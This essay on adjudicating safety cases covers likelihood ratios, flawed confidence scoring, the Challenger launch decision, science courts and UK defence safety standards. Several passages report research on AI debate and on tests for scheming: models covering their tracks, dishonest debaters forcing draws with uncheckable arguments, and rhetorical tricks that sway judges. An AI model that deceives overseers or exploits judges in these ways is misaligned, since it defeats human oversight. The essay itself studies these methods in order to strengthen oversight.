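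The bolder reading is a poor basis for a safety decision because each side could choose the position it prefers. Suppose one laboratory finds that the pump's adhesive irritates skin, another finds that it doesn't, and each says the other made a mistake. If nothing else bears on the question, the cautious adjudicator accepts neither result, and the decision about the pump depends on which side has the burden of proof. If someone discovers that the second laboratory tested an old version of the adhesive, and nobody disputes this, the adjudicator accepts the first laboratory's result.

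An adjudicator might also have a reason to prefer one argument. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes later versions of the framework in which an attack fails if its target is strictly preferable to the attacking argument, for instance because the target comes from a more reliable source. If the first laboratory tested 2,000 people and the second tested 20, the adjudicator could let only the first laboratory's attack count. This resolves the deadlock, but the result now depends on the adjudicator's preference, so the adjudicator should write down the reason for it.

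### The problem with the last word

Dung summarises the principle behind his theory with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". He illustrates it with two people whose countries are at war. The first says that their governments cannot negotiate because the second person's government does not recognise the first's. The second replies that neither government recognises the other. The first then says, "But your government is a terrorist government", which is meant to justify only the first government's refusal to recognise the other. If the exchange ends there, the first person wins.

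The example also shows a weakness in using this method to make decisions. The winning remark is an accusation without evidence, and it wins only because nobody answers it. An adjudicator therefore has to check that each argument is worth including in the framework before applying the rules.

Modgil shows that the outcome of a dialogue matches the outcome of the underlying arguments if the participants make every argument available to them. Real participants run out of time or overlook a good reply. When the developers answer the counter-case and the opposing team then checks their answers, the opposing team has the last word. The adjudicator should ask the developers whether they can answer any new point it raises there before treating that point as unanswered.

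In the dialogues that Modgil describes, asking why a claim is true also counts as an attack until the other side gives a reason. This is useful when the developers have made an assumption without defending it. But an opposing team could ask 200 such questions in an afternoon, and the developers might need months to answer them. The adjudicator could limit the number of questions or require the opposing team to explain what would change if an answer were unsatisfactory.

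The framework also treats strong and weak attacks alike unless someone adds preferences. To compare their strength, the adjudicator has to look at the evidence.

### Likelihood ratios

A passed test is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The adjudicator updates a judgement by multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio.

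Suppose the adjudicator begins by thinking that the odds are 4 to 1 that the pump is adequately safe, perhaps because four out of five similar pumps have proved to be. The pump then passes the developers' dose test. The developers estimate that a safe pump has a 0.9 probability of passing and an unsafe pump has a 0.6 probability. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds rise to 6 to 1. (All these figures are invented.)

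The opposing team shows that the second figure, the probability that an unsafe pump passes the test, is too low. Most unsafe pumps have problems that a dose test cannot detect, such as an irritating adhesive or cartridges that patients confuse, so the probability should be 0.85. This lowers the likelihood ratio of the passed test to only about 1.06.

The team then watches patients load the pump at home, and several choose the wrong cartridge. The two sides agree that the probability of this result is 0.1 if the pump is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25.

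| Stage | Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Odds that the pump is safe | Probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Passed test, with the developers' figure | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Passed test, with the corrected figure | 1.06 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| After the home trial as well | 0.25 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |

The team's correction to the dose test figure undercuts the developers' evidence. Even if the team proved that unsafe pumps pass the test as often as safe ones, the probability that the pump is safe would only return to the original 80%. The home trial is evidence of danger, so it can push that probability far below 80%.

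In their Assurance 2.0 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby describe another popular measure, which the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim devised. If p is the probability of the evidence when the claim is true and q is its probability when the claim is false, the measure is:

(p − q) / (p + q)

The measure runs from −1, for evidence that could occur only if the claim were false, to 1, for evidence that could occur only if it were true. Evidence equally probable either way scores zero. The dose test scores 0.2 with the developers' figure and about 0.03 with the corrected one, and the home trial scores −0.6. The measure contains the same information as the likelihood ratio but may be easier to read because favourable and unfavourable evidence have opposite signs.

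### Starting points and shared evidence

The final 51% depends heavily on the starting odds. An adjudicator who began at 1 to 1 would end at about 21%, and one who began at 9 to 1 would end at about 70%. Both would agree that the evidence as a whole favours danger over safety by about 3.8 to 1. Publishing that figure separately from the starting odds helps readers with a different initial view do their own calculation.

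Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people can be very confident in a claim mainly because they believed it already. In the developers' version of the pump example, the adjudicator was already 80% confident before anyone tested the pump, so the final 86% is less reassuring than it sounds. The people who assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" made a similar mistake.

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the pump is safe. Among safe pumps, passing the dose test must not change the probability of the home trial's result, and the same must be true among unsafe pumps. This assumption probably doesn't quite hold here, because an unsafe pump that passes the dose test is more likely than other unsafe pumps to have a cartridge problem. The figure of 0.4 should therefore be slightly higher, and the final probability slightly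 below 51%.

The error can be much larger when several tests measure the same thing. Nine of Google DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness follow one pattern. Suppose an adjudicator starts at odds of 4 to 1 and has nine such favourable results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the results are independent, the odds rise to about 154 to 1, or more than 99%. If one result determines the other eight, the odds rise only to 6 to 1, or 86%. Real tests usually fall between these two cases, and the adjudicator may have little idea where.

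Bloomfield and Rushby use the mathematics of confirmation to explain which further evidence is most useful. The best evidence would be surprising given the first piece alone but unsurprising if the claim were true. After many passed tests, another pass is unsurprising and adds little. An analysis of the software's code, or an inspection of pumps that patients have returned, would add more because it could reveal different faults.

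### Why a score for the whole case can mislead

Several researchers have tried to calculate how confident people should be in an entire safety case. Typically, an analyst rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a score for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of these techniques for NASA. They tried to reproduce each published example, then altered it to see whether the score still made sense.

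Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the 12 proposals. Two of the other three lacked a worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example did not suit their method. Bloomfield and Rushby later overstated this finding when they wrote that Graydon and Holloway had shown all 12 could give implausible results.

In one altered example, a safety case covers 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with very poor evidence, the score for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards kept it high. They then counted nineteen of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08. Under the technique's own rule, the case was acceptable at 0.77 but not at 0.08.

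Another technique gave a similarly odd result. Lowering an analyst's confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. Hardly anyone who distrusted the list that much would be 86% sure that the system was safe.

A third technique rated a hazard log on questions such as whether a second person had checked it and whether there was information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two incompetent engineers, one who compiled the log and one who checked it. The log could receive top marks because records showing that the engineers were incompetent would count as information about their competence.

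Supporters had little evidence to set against these examples. For one technique, researchers asked 31 master's students to assess short arguments. The technique's answers differed from the students' by roughly one point on a five-point scale, about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. However, the researchers had used the same answers to set up the technique. After a presentation on a second technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had no data on whether it did.

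Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique could fail in extreme cases and still work well in ordinary ones, but say its supporters would need experiments or historical studies to prove that it does. They suggest checking whether different people get similar scores for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments about one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Until such evidence exists, they think a number may be riskier than a verbal judgement because people may trust it more than it deserves.

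They criticize these techniques without claiming that probability theory is wrong. The likelihood ratio is also a more modest tool, since it measures how far some evidence should change an opinion about one claim. But their complaint that nobody has trustworthy figures to put into the formulas applies here too. In the pump example, the developers and the opposing team could argue for weeks about whether the right figure is 0.6 or 0.85, but writing the figure down makes clear what they disagree about.

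### Checking soundness first

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques gave strange results because people used one calculation both to measure confidence in the argument and to detect whether the argument made sense. Probability is badly suited to the second task. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that the argument is sound, which means that every step follows from the claims beneath it, the evidence is good enough for each claim it supports, and there is no known credible doubt that could change the decision. They estimate probabilities only for arguments that pass.

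In the example of the 21 hazards, the argument fails the first check because the evidence about one hazard is poor, however good the rest is. Counting nineteen of the hazards as one doesn't change this result. The case with an untrustworthy list of hazards fails the same check.

Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is plausible, but when they published it they had not yet tried their approach on Graydon and Holloway's examples. Their own calculations could also give odd results. One multiplies the confidence in all the supporting claims, so deleting a claim raises the total. They reply that the argument would normally be unsound without the deleted claim, so the assessors would have to repair it before calculating anything. In August 2025 they added a note saying they no longer recommended this method or their other 2024 method for general use, because they had developed more precise ones.

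They write that the absolute values of such numbers mean little, and they use them mainly to compare arguments about the same system or to decide where more work would be worthwhile. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls such ways of assessing confidence from outside the argument "fairly weak". In a longer report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case, and they also want assessors to consider the objections and the doubts that remain. If a claim itself includes a probability, such as a maximum failure rate, they prefer developers to argue for that figure inside the safety case.

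Barrett and colleagues followed the same order in their review. They found unanswered objections and gaps in the logic of Google DeepMind's case, so they did not go on to assess confidence in its top claim.

An adjudicator should apply the check to the counter-case too. A team that argues "the old pump caused reactions, so the new one will" has left out the claim that both pumps use the same adhesive, and a high probability assigned to the incident reports should not strengthen its argument.

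The drawback of checking soundness first is that critics can find a flaw in almost any safety case, as Ladkin observed. If any flaw were enough to reject a case, the check would fail safe systems as well as dangerous ones. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to accept doubts if the risks are small enough, so somebody still has to judge how much each flaw matters.

### Words instead of numbers

Barrett and colleagues considered likelihood ratios for Google DeepMind's tests but decided not to publish any. They thought the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much. The main disputes were also about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would apply in real use, which more precise arithmetic would not have resolved.

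The reviewers used five categories instead: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The categories describe how strongly the evidence supports a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. The reviewers rated each step from the tests to the conclusion separately.

| Claim | Tests of stealth | Tests of situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
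| The tests are a good guide to the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

This is more informative than an overall score because it shows that the reviewers largely accepted the test results but doubted what Google DeepMind had inferred from them. For example, they found the test in which a model must cover its tracks especially valuable because it combines several skills that a scheming model would need. But they gave little weight to poor results on a long strategic task, since a model could fail it because of bad planning rather than poor stealth.

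The two reviewers who did this work found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles. But the review reports that the results "were not directly useful" and recommends the exercise only if time permits. An adjudicator with two weeks might reserve it for the few pieces of evidence that the decision depends on.

Words can also hide disagreement. Two people who both call the evidence "moderate" might have likelihood ratios of 2 and 20 in mind. As a compromise, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts choose a phrase and the assessor convert it into a representative probability: 0.99 for "very confident", 0.9 for "confident", 0.5 for "neutral", 0.1 for "surprised" and 0.01 for "very surprised".

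The choice of measure then matters. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, evidence moves an expert from neutral to confident. They calculate a score of 0.26 on a measure from the economist John Maynard Keynes and call this "rather lukewarm". But when an expert starts at neutral, the score cannot exceed 0.30, even if the expert becomes certain. The same change of opinion corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, which most people would consider fairly strong. An adjudicator should therefore use one measure throughout and explain what high and low values mean.

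### Finding out which disputes matter

Rough numbers can still help an adjudicator decide which disagreements are worth resolving. In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby advise against numerical assessments in most cases, but say that "what if" experiments with a range of values can be very enlightening.

Suppose the regulator will approve the pump only if the probability that it is adequately safe is at least 95%. The two sides still disagree about the dose test. The final probability after the home trial is 60% with the developers' figure of 0.6 and 51% with the opposing team's figure of 0.85. Neither is close to 95%, so the adjudicator can leave that dispute unresolved.

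Even without the home trial, the dose test could not have been enough. To raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, the test would need a likelihood ratio of 4.75, so an unsafe pump would have to pass less than about 19% of the time, but the developers themselves estimate that it would pass 60% of the time. They would do better to redesign the cartridges so that patients cannot confuse them, then repeat the home trial.

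## Deciding when the two sides still disagree

An adjudicator can compare every claim with its counter-claim and still not know whether the system is safe. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. In a safety case this is normally the developers, so if nobody can tell whether the pump is safe, patients don't get it. But people under pressure can reverse this rule without noticing. Several engineers believed this happened the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight.

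### The eve of the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would move too slowly to hold back the hot gas. Engineer Roger Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had leaked past a ring on that flight than on any other.

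On a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, not to launch below 53°F. Marshall's managers disputed the reasoning, and one said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, and he couldn't. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

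In an ordinary review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the engineers had instead been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund testified that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work", and said he realised only days later that the roles had switched.

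The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of the seals held. The engineers argued only that the shuttle would be flying in conditions for which nobody had adequate evidence. That argument is an undercutting defeater, and it should be enough to stop a launch if the burden of proof lies with the people who want to go ahead.

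Marshall's managers denied that they had reversed the burden of proof. They thought they had questioned Thiokol much as they would in any review, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in the Marshall center history *Power to Explore*. The chapter also faults Thiokol's analysis because nobody had plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all 24 earlier flights. Such a plot would have shown damage in the relevant joints on all four flights below 63°F, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The engineers therefore had the data for a much stronger counter-case, but only a few hours to find it.

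The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded from archival research that the Challenger launch was a mistake, not misconduct. Vaughan (1997) explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that some engineers favoured launching, but the commission called only opponents to testify. All but two of the engineers thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. The engineers who objected that night had repeatedly recommended flying despite earlier O-ring damage. NASA's technical culture required numbers for any recommendation, so the managers were following their usual rules when they asked for them.

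Vaughan's account makes it harder to blame a few reckless managers, but it also shows how a rule that seems fair can reverse the burden of proof. If both sides must produce firm numbers and the launch is already scheduled, missing data count in favour of launching. With hindsight, Vaughan thinks NASA should have kept requiring quantitative evidence to launch, but accepted engineers' concerns and hunches as enough to stop.

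### When a counter-case fails

A company that requires counter-cases could make the same mistake. Suppose the pump's opposing team works for twelve weeks and cannot prove that the pump will hurt anyone. A manager might then argue that the pump must be safe because the company paid experts to find a danger and they failed. Before either side starts work, the adjudicator should therefore adopt a written rule that **a failed counter-case does not establish safety**. The developers still have to establish the top claim with their own evidence.

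The better a team is at finding danger, the more reassuring its failed counter-case is. Suppose 20 of every 100 submitted pumps are unsafe, and opposing teams never condemn a safe one. With full access, teams expose 12 of the 20. That leaves 88 pumps, of which eight, or about 9%, are unsafe. With two days and no pump to test, teams expose only one. About 19% of the remaining pumps are then unsafe, barely below the original 20%, so a failed counter-case under those conditions is little evidence of safety.

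The adjudicator also needs a standard for how sure to be that a system is safe before approving it. One way to set it is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If approving an unsafe pump would be 19 times as bad as delaying a safe one, approval and delay have equal expected harm when the probability that the pump is safe is 95%. Below that, delay is better.

An adjudicator should be willing to order a short pause on weaker evidence than would justify a lasting ban, because a short delay does less harm. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, worried that a permanent 53°F limit could postpone the launch until April. But Vaughan notes that NASA could have launched that same afternoon, when forecasters expected 40–50°F. Although that was still colder than Thiokol advised, it gave NASA an option between launching at once and waiting until spring.

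### Who should rule

The people with final authority over Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it or that its engineers still objected. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard the next morning that some people at Thiokol had worried about the weather but that the issue had been resolved. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. Whoever rules on a counter-case should therefore receive both documents directly and have the power to stop the system.

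| Adjudicator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company executive | Knows the system and can decide in a day | Often answers for the launch date as well as for safety, as Lund did |
| Company board | Can overrule the executive | May lack technical knowledge, and has a duty to the company |
| Independent panel | Can combine the right expertise with no stake in the result | Can only advise, unless the company or the law gives it authority |
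| Regulator | Can refuse permission and enforce conditions | Needs legal powers and enough specialist staff |
| Court | Can compel disclosure and must usually explain its ruling | Is slow, and its judges are seldom experts on the system |

An executive can reasonably decide whether to run a trial that affects only the company's own staff and that the company can stop within minutes. If a mistake could seriously harm outsiders, someone outside the company should decide. For a pump, an independent panel could rule on the disputed facts, and a regulator could then decide how much risk is acceptable. A court is more useful afterwards, to check whether the regulator acted lawfully.

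### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, of the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, proposed a similar division of work in 1967. Jurs (2010) explains in *Science Court* that Kantrowitz wanted to separate scientific facts from the political and moral parts of a decision, and to separate judges from advocates. Kantrowitz called his idea an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", but journalists preferred "science court".

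A task force set up under President Ford worked out the procedure. Experts on each side would first list the facts they agreed on, then argue about the rest in front of judges, who would be scientists from neighbouring fields. For example, the judges could decide how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but not how many society should accept in return for electricity. Critics called the plan naive and unworkable, and some feared it would give official scientists too much authority. Leading scientific societies supported the plan by January 1977, but Jimmy Carter then became president, his administration had other priorities, and nobody ever ran the full-scale test.

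Minnesota came close to holding a science court when its governor proposed one to examine the health and safety effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were protesting against. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978) includes an account of why the court never met. The farmers wanted it to consider whether the line was necessary, and they wanted the governor to be the judge, but he refused both requests. Even a correct ruling on health would not have settled the farmers' basic grievance, which, according to two academics who interviewed protesters, was having to give up their land without their consent.

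The US Department of Energy had more success in 1977, when it used advocates, critics and an evaluation panel to compare eleven designs for fusion reactors. The organiser was generally pleased, though he said some critics had not taken their job seriously. Others changed their minds when an advocate produced convincing evidence. Kantrowitz thought the procedure went ahead because the department had the power to impose it, a power Minnesota's governor lacked.

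Allan Mazur, who served on the task force, later ran the opening stages of a small trial about the health effects of power lines. Mazur recalls in *The Science Court* (1993) that the scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. He asked the scientists who were worried about the lines for a list of factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable, but generally found the revised list much better. In this and other small trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected, and nobody had the data to settle the remaining disputes.

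Mazur therefore concluded that a science court did not need judges. A referee could help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about, and leave the rest to policymakers. An adjudicator could use the same exercise before a hearing, but somebody still has to decide whether patients may use the pump while the data are missing.

Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be persuaded. A developer that already has permission to sell its pump has little to gain from facing a counter-case, so a voluntary scheme tends to miss systems already in use.

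### Can a less expert judge choose correctly?

An adjudicator will usually know less about the system than either side does. AI researchers have studied a similar problem since 2018, when Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human or a weaker AI system judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in early experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. The improvement had not carried over to experiments where this information gap was small or absent.

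Later studies compared debate with advice from a single AI system arguing for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% and worked better than a single adviser. It helped both people who began with mainstream beliefs about the disease and those who began sceptical.

The newest results are more mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 non-experts. In the basic version, each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy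 went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

This gives some support for letting an adjudicator hear a counter-case, since reading only a safety case is much like listening to a single adviser. But people who had read a debate still did only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

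AI judges gained less consistently. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though the drop could have been due to chance. A company should not assume that a cheaper model will judge a dispute better after reading both sides.

These judges read short debates with only two possible answers. An adjudicator with several weeks can ask questions and order tests, so the accuracy figures may not apply to a real safety decision.

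### When the more persuasive side is wrong

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can sway a human judge. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. Neither side was allowed to invent facts.

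Each of 369 judges read one debate and chose a culprit. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. There were too few judges to establish the effect of any single trick.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary bad writing may have less effect. But a developer could easily do the same by testing several versions of its safety case on AI models and submitting the most persuasive one.

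Some bad arguments are hard to expose even without tricks. Buhl and colleagues describe "obfuscated arguments", which contain a flaw that neither side can find with the computing power available. In traditional AI debate, a dishonest debater can use one to force a draw. Developers gain nothing from a draw if the adjudicator respects the burden of proof, because a claim that rests on a 900-page calculation nobody can check in time remains unproven. An opposing team could also produce an uncheckable argument, so the adjudicator should not rely on any argument that its author can't break into steps short enough for someone else to verify.

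Discussion can also make a panel's verdict worse. In panels of similar judges, Carro and colleagues found that a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Adjudicators on a panel should therefore have different backgrounds, and each should write down a verdict before they talk. Someone should also check the most important fact at its source, because a persuasive summary of a test report can leave out the test's results.

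### Ending the exchange

The adjudicator should fix the number of replies in advance, or the side with more staff can outlast the other. In a reasonable sequence, the developers answer the counter-case, the opposing team responds, and the developers answer only the new points in that response. The adjudicator can allow another round if a particular fact could change the decision, but not because one side has found a better way to word its argument.

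There are then four possible outcomes:

- Approve, if the safety case meets the standard and a named person accepts the remaining doubts.
- Approve with limits, if the evidence supports a narrower claim. The limits must match the doubt. Selling the pump to only 500 patients would reduce the number who confuse the cartridges, but would not make the mistake any less likely for each patient.
- Ask for named evidence, if one or two tests could settle the matter. The adjudicator should specify who runs them, by when, and what result would be good enough.
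- Refuse, if the top claim is false or the developers have no realistic way to support it. The decision should make clear which of these applies, because "shown to be dangerous" and "not shown to be safe" call for different warnings to people who already use the system.

### One dispute and its written decision

In the dispute about the AI agent that sorts patients' messages, for example, the manufacturer wants to use the agent at all twenty clinics and still claims that it passes on at least 99% of urgent messages. The two sides still disagree about how common mixed messages will be. These make up only 5% of urgent messages at the first clinic, where staff taught patients to use the app's button, but 15% at the other nineteen.

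In their last reply, the developers offer to train patients everywhere and predict that the share will fall to 5%. The opposing team answers that one clinic is not enough evidence for that. A regulator has appointed a nurse, a statistician and a software engineer to decide. (These details are also invented.)

The panel cannot tell whether the training will work elsewhere, and because the developers bear the burden of proof, it decides that point against them. Even at the first clinic, the claim is uncertain. The estimated miss rate there is 0.9%, but it relies on a test with only 100 mixed messages, of which the agent missed ten. That test can't rule out a true miss rate of 15% on such messages, which would put the overall rate at about 1.1%. The panel votes two to one for a limited approval.

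| Part of the decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent passes on at least 99% of urgent messages at all twenty clinics |
| Finding | False at present for nineteen clinics, where the estimated miss rate is 1.8%; not established for the first |
| Permission | Six months at the first clinic only, provided that a nurse reads the whole queue every two hours, day and night |
| Evidence required for wider use | Training and a two-month count of mixed messages at three more clinics, and a test on 500 new mixed messages chosen by the opposing team |
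| Result that would be good enough | Mixed messages make up at most 5% of urgent messages at each of the three clinics, and the agent misses no more than 45 of the 500 |
| Residual doubts | All the test messages were in English, and the first clinic's figure covers one month; the regulator's head of medical devices accepts both doubts for six months |
| Dissent | The nurse would have refused, because she expects staff to skim the queue once they have found few emergencies in it |
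| Conditions for reopening | An urgent message waits more than two hours, staff miss more than one check in fifty, mixed messages exceed one in sixteen in any month, or the developers change the agent |

The panel gave permission because it accepted that a nurse will see, within two hours, any urgent message the agent misses. It has not accepted the developers' claim that the agent passes on 99% of urgent messages. The dissenting nurse doubts that nurses will see the missed messages in time, so the panel requires the clinic to log every check. If she is right, the log may show it before a patient is harmed. A nurse could still skim a message and log the check as done, so the panel also asks the opposing team to slip a few fake urgent messages into the queue each month.

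The nurse should write the entry about her dissent herself. When Thiokol announced its final recommendation on Challenger, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. People at the other sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The panel should ask each member individually and send the full decision, including the dissent, to everyone who can switch the agent off.

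## What safety standards and regulators already require

The regulator in the dispute over the message-sorting agent chose to hear an opposing team. Developers in established industries already have duties that serve some of the same purposes. There are four kinds, which the pump can illustrate:

- Disclose contrary evidence: the developers report that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions.
- Answer known objections: they explain why the new pump will not cause them, or what they have done to reduce the risk.
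- Submit to independent assessment: someone outside the project examines the safety case.
- Commission a full opposing argument: someone builds the strongest case that the pump is unsafe.

British military contractors have duties of the first three kinds. Nuclear operators have them in different forms, as do companies that follow UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. None of them has to commission a full opposing argument.

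### Counter-evidence in defence contracts

Defence Standard 00-056 is a set of safety requirements that Britain's Ministry of Defence can write into its contracts. The first part of the standard, the Ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), defines counter-evidence as evidence with "the potential to refute specific safety claims". It can come from an accident, a design review or a change in the conditions of use.

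Contractors must carry out engineering work that is "capable of detecting counter-evidence", so they cannot comply just by reporting whatever turns up. The pump's one-year trial would be hard to defend under this rule, because it was too small to detect serious reactions reliably. However, the ministry sets no figure for how likely a test must be to reveal a problem.

Contractors must also record in their safety plan the most effective methods for showing that requirements are met, "or providing counter-evidence". A contractor could take the "or" as permission to plan only for favourable results.

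If the contractor finds counter-evidence, it must be traceable from the safety case report, the summary that officials read. The report doesn't have to present it prominently, so an official who never follows the references could approve the system without seeing it. Where the evidence has gaps, the report itself must justify operating the system anyway and explain how to reduce the remaining risk. Contractors therefore have to answer objections about missing evidence, at least when they acknowledge the gap.

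If the contractor supports the equipment in service, it must also compare the safety case with data on accidents, faults and human errors. An earlier edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), required contractors to collect such data to "validate, and strengthen where appropriate" the safety case. If the data might refute the case, they had to check whether it did. Under the 2023 edition, they look for differences between experience and the predictions, such as a death rate well above the estimate. This is closer to the inverted question at BlackBerry QNX, because contractors start by looking for possible errors.

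The Ministry of Defence also warns that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly because of how they are designed. Contractors need to analyse any such behaviour to find out whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence. For the message-sorting agent, that would mean investigating an odd decision even if no patient came to harm.

The 2023 edition turned every "should" in the requirements into "shall", to avoid commercial ambiguity. The ministry can still agree to remove or change a requirement for a particular contract. The larger weakness is that the contractor, which wants the ministry to accept the system, looks for the counter-evidence, decides what counts and writes the report.

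### Independent safety auditors

The standard provides for two kinds of auditor. A contractor must appoint its own auditor, who may be an employee but must be independent of the areas being audited. This auditor mainly checks that the contractor is following its safety plan.

An independent safety auditor comes from a separate organisation, works for the ministry, and judges whether the results of the safety work are "correct, valid and fit for purpose". Contractors must give the auditor reasonable access to their safety data, but only "if one is appointed".

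The rules on independence have become stricter. In 2007 the ministry could allow a contractor's own employee to serve as independent safety auditor, although it could reject any candidate without giving reasons. Under the 2023 edition, the ministry appoints the auditor.

The wording on access has become narrower. In 2007 an auditor employed by the ministry could visit the contractor's premises and see any records that the responsible official considered necessary, whether or not the contract mentioned them. The 2023 edition provides for reasonable access to the "information set", the contractor's collected safety data. That could still support much of an opposing team's work, because the information set must allow someone else to review and repeat every safety-related analysis.

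The auditor's title has caused confusion about the job. The role was to be called "independent safety assessor" until late in the drafting of the original standard, when the title was changed to "auditor". An auditor might reasonably check only whether the contractor followed its plan, while an assessor would be expected to judge whether the plan and its results were any good. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and neglect the substance. He noted that the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard a similar complaint from a former railway inspector, who said auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

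The IET, a professional body for engineers, gives the auditor a larger role in its model description. The auditor carries out analyses "independent from, and in addition to" those of the contractor, the ministry's project team and the military users. This auditor could find the pump's allergy problem even if the developers had not put it in their hazard log. Of the existing roles, this is the closest to an opposing team.

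But an auditor is supposed to be impartial. The principles in *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026), part of the ministry's safety manual, are meant to help separate auditors "reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances". Auditors should be independent of the activity "whenever possible", and always free from bias and conflicts of interest. A team told to argue that a system is unsafe could not be impartial in this way. If the ministry wanted a counter-case, it would need to appoint a separate team, and could then ask the auditor to assess both arguments.

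The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires a contractor to assess how serious each audit finding is and correct "any agreed non-conformities or other issues". The 2007 edition required the contractor to correct any non-conformity that an audit found, and did not mention agreement. The guidance volume adds that the safety plan should explain how findings will be judged and reported, and who will be told if nobody acts on them in time.

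Who makes the final decision has also changed. In 2007, if the contractor and the responsible official could not agree to accept a risk, they were supposed to negotiate with the help of an independent arbitrator acceptable to both. Under the 2023 edition, only an accountable person can judge whether the risk is low enough, and the ministry must name one for every system.

### Cross-examination without an opponent

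In its manual, the Military Aviation Authority compares the person presenting a safety case for military aircraft to a defence lawyer, whose claim fails if cross-examination shows that the evidence does not support it. Unlike a criminal court, the authority puts the burden of proof on the defence, stating that activities "are not presumed innocent until proven guilty".

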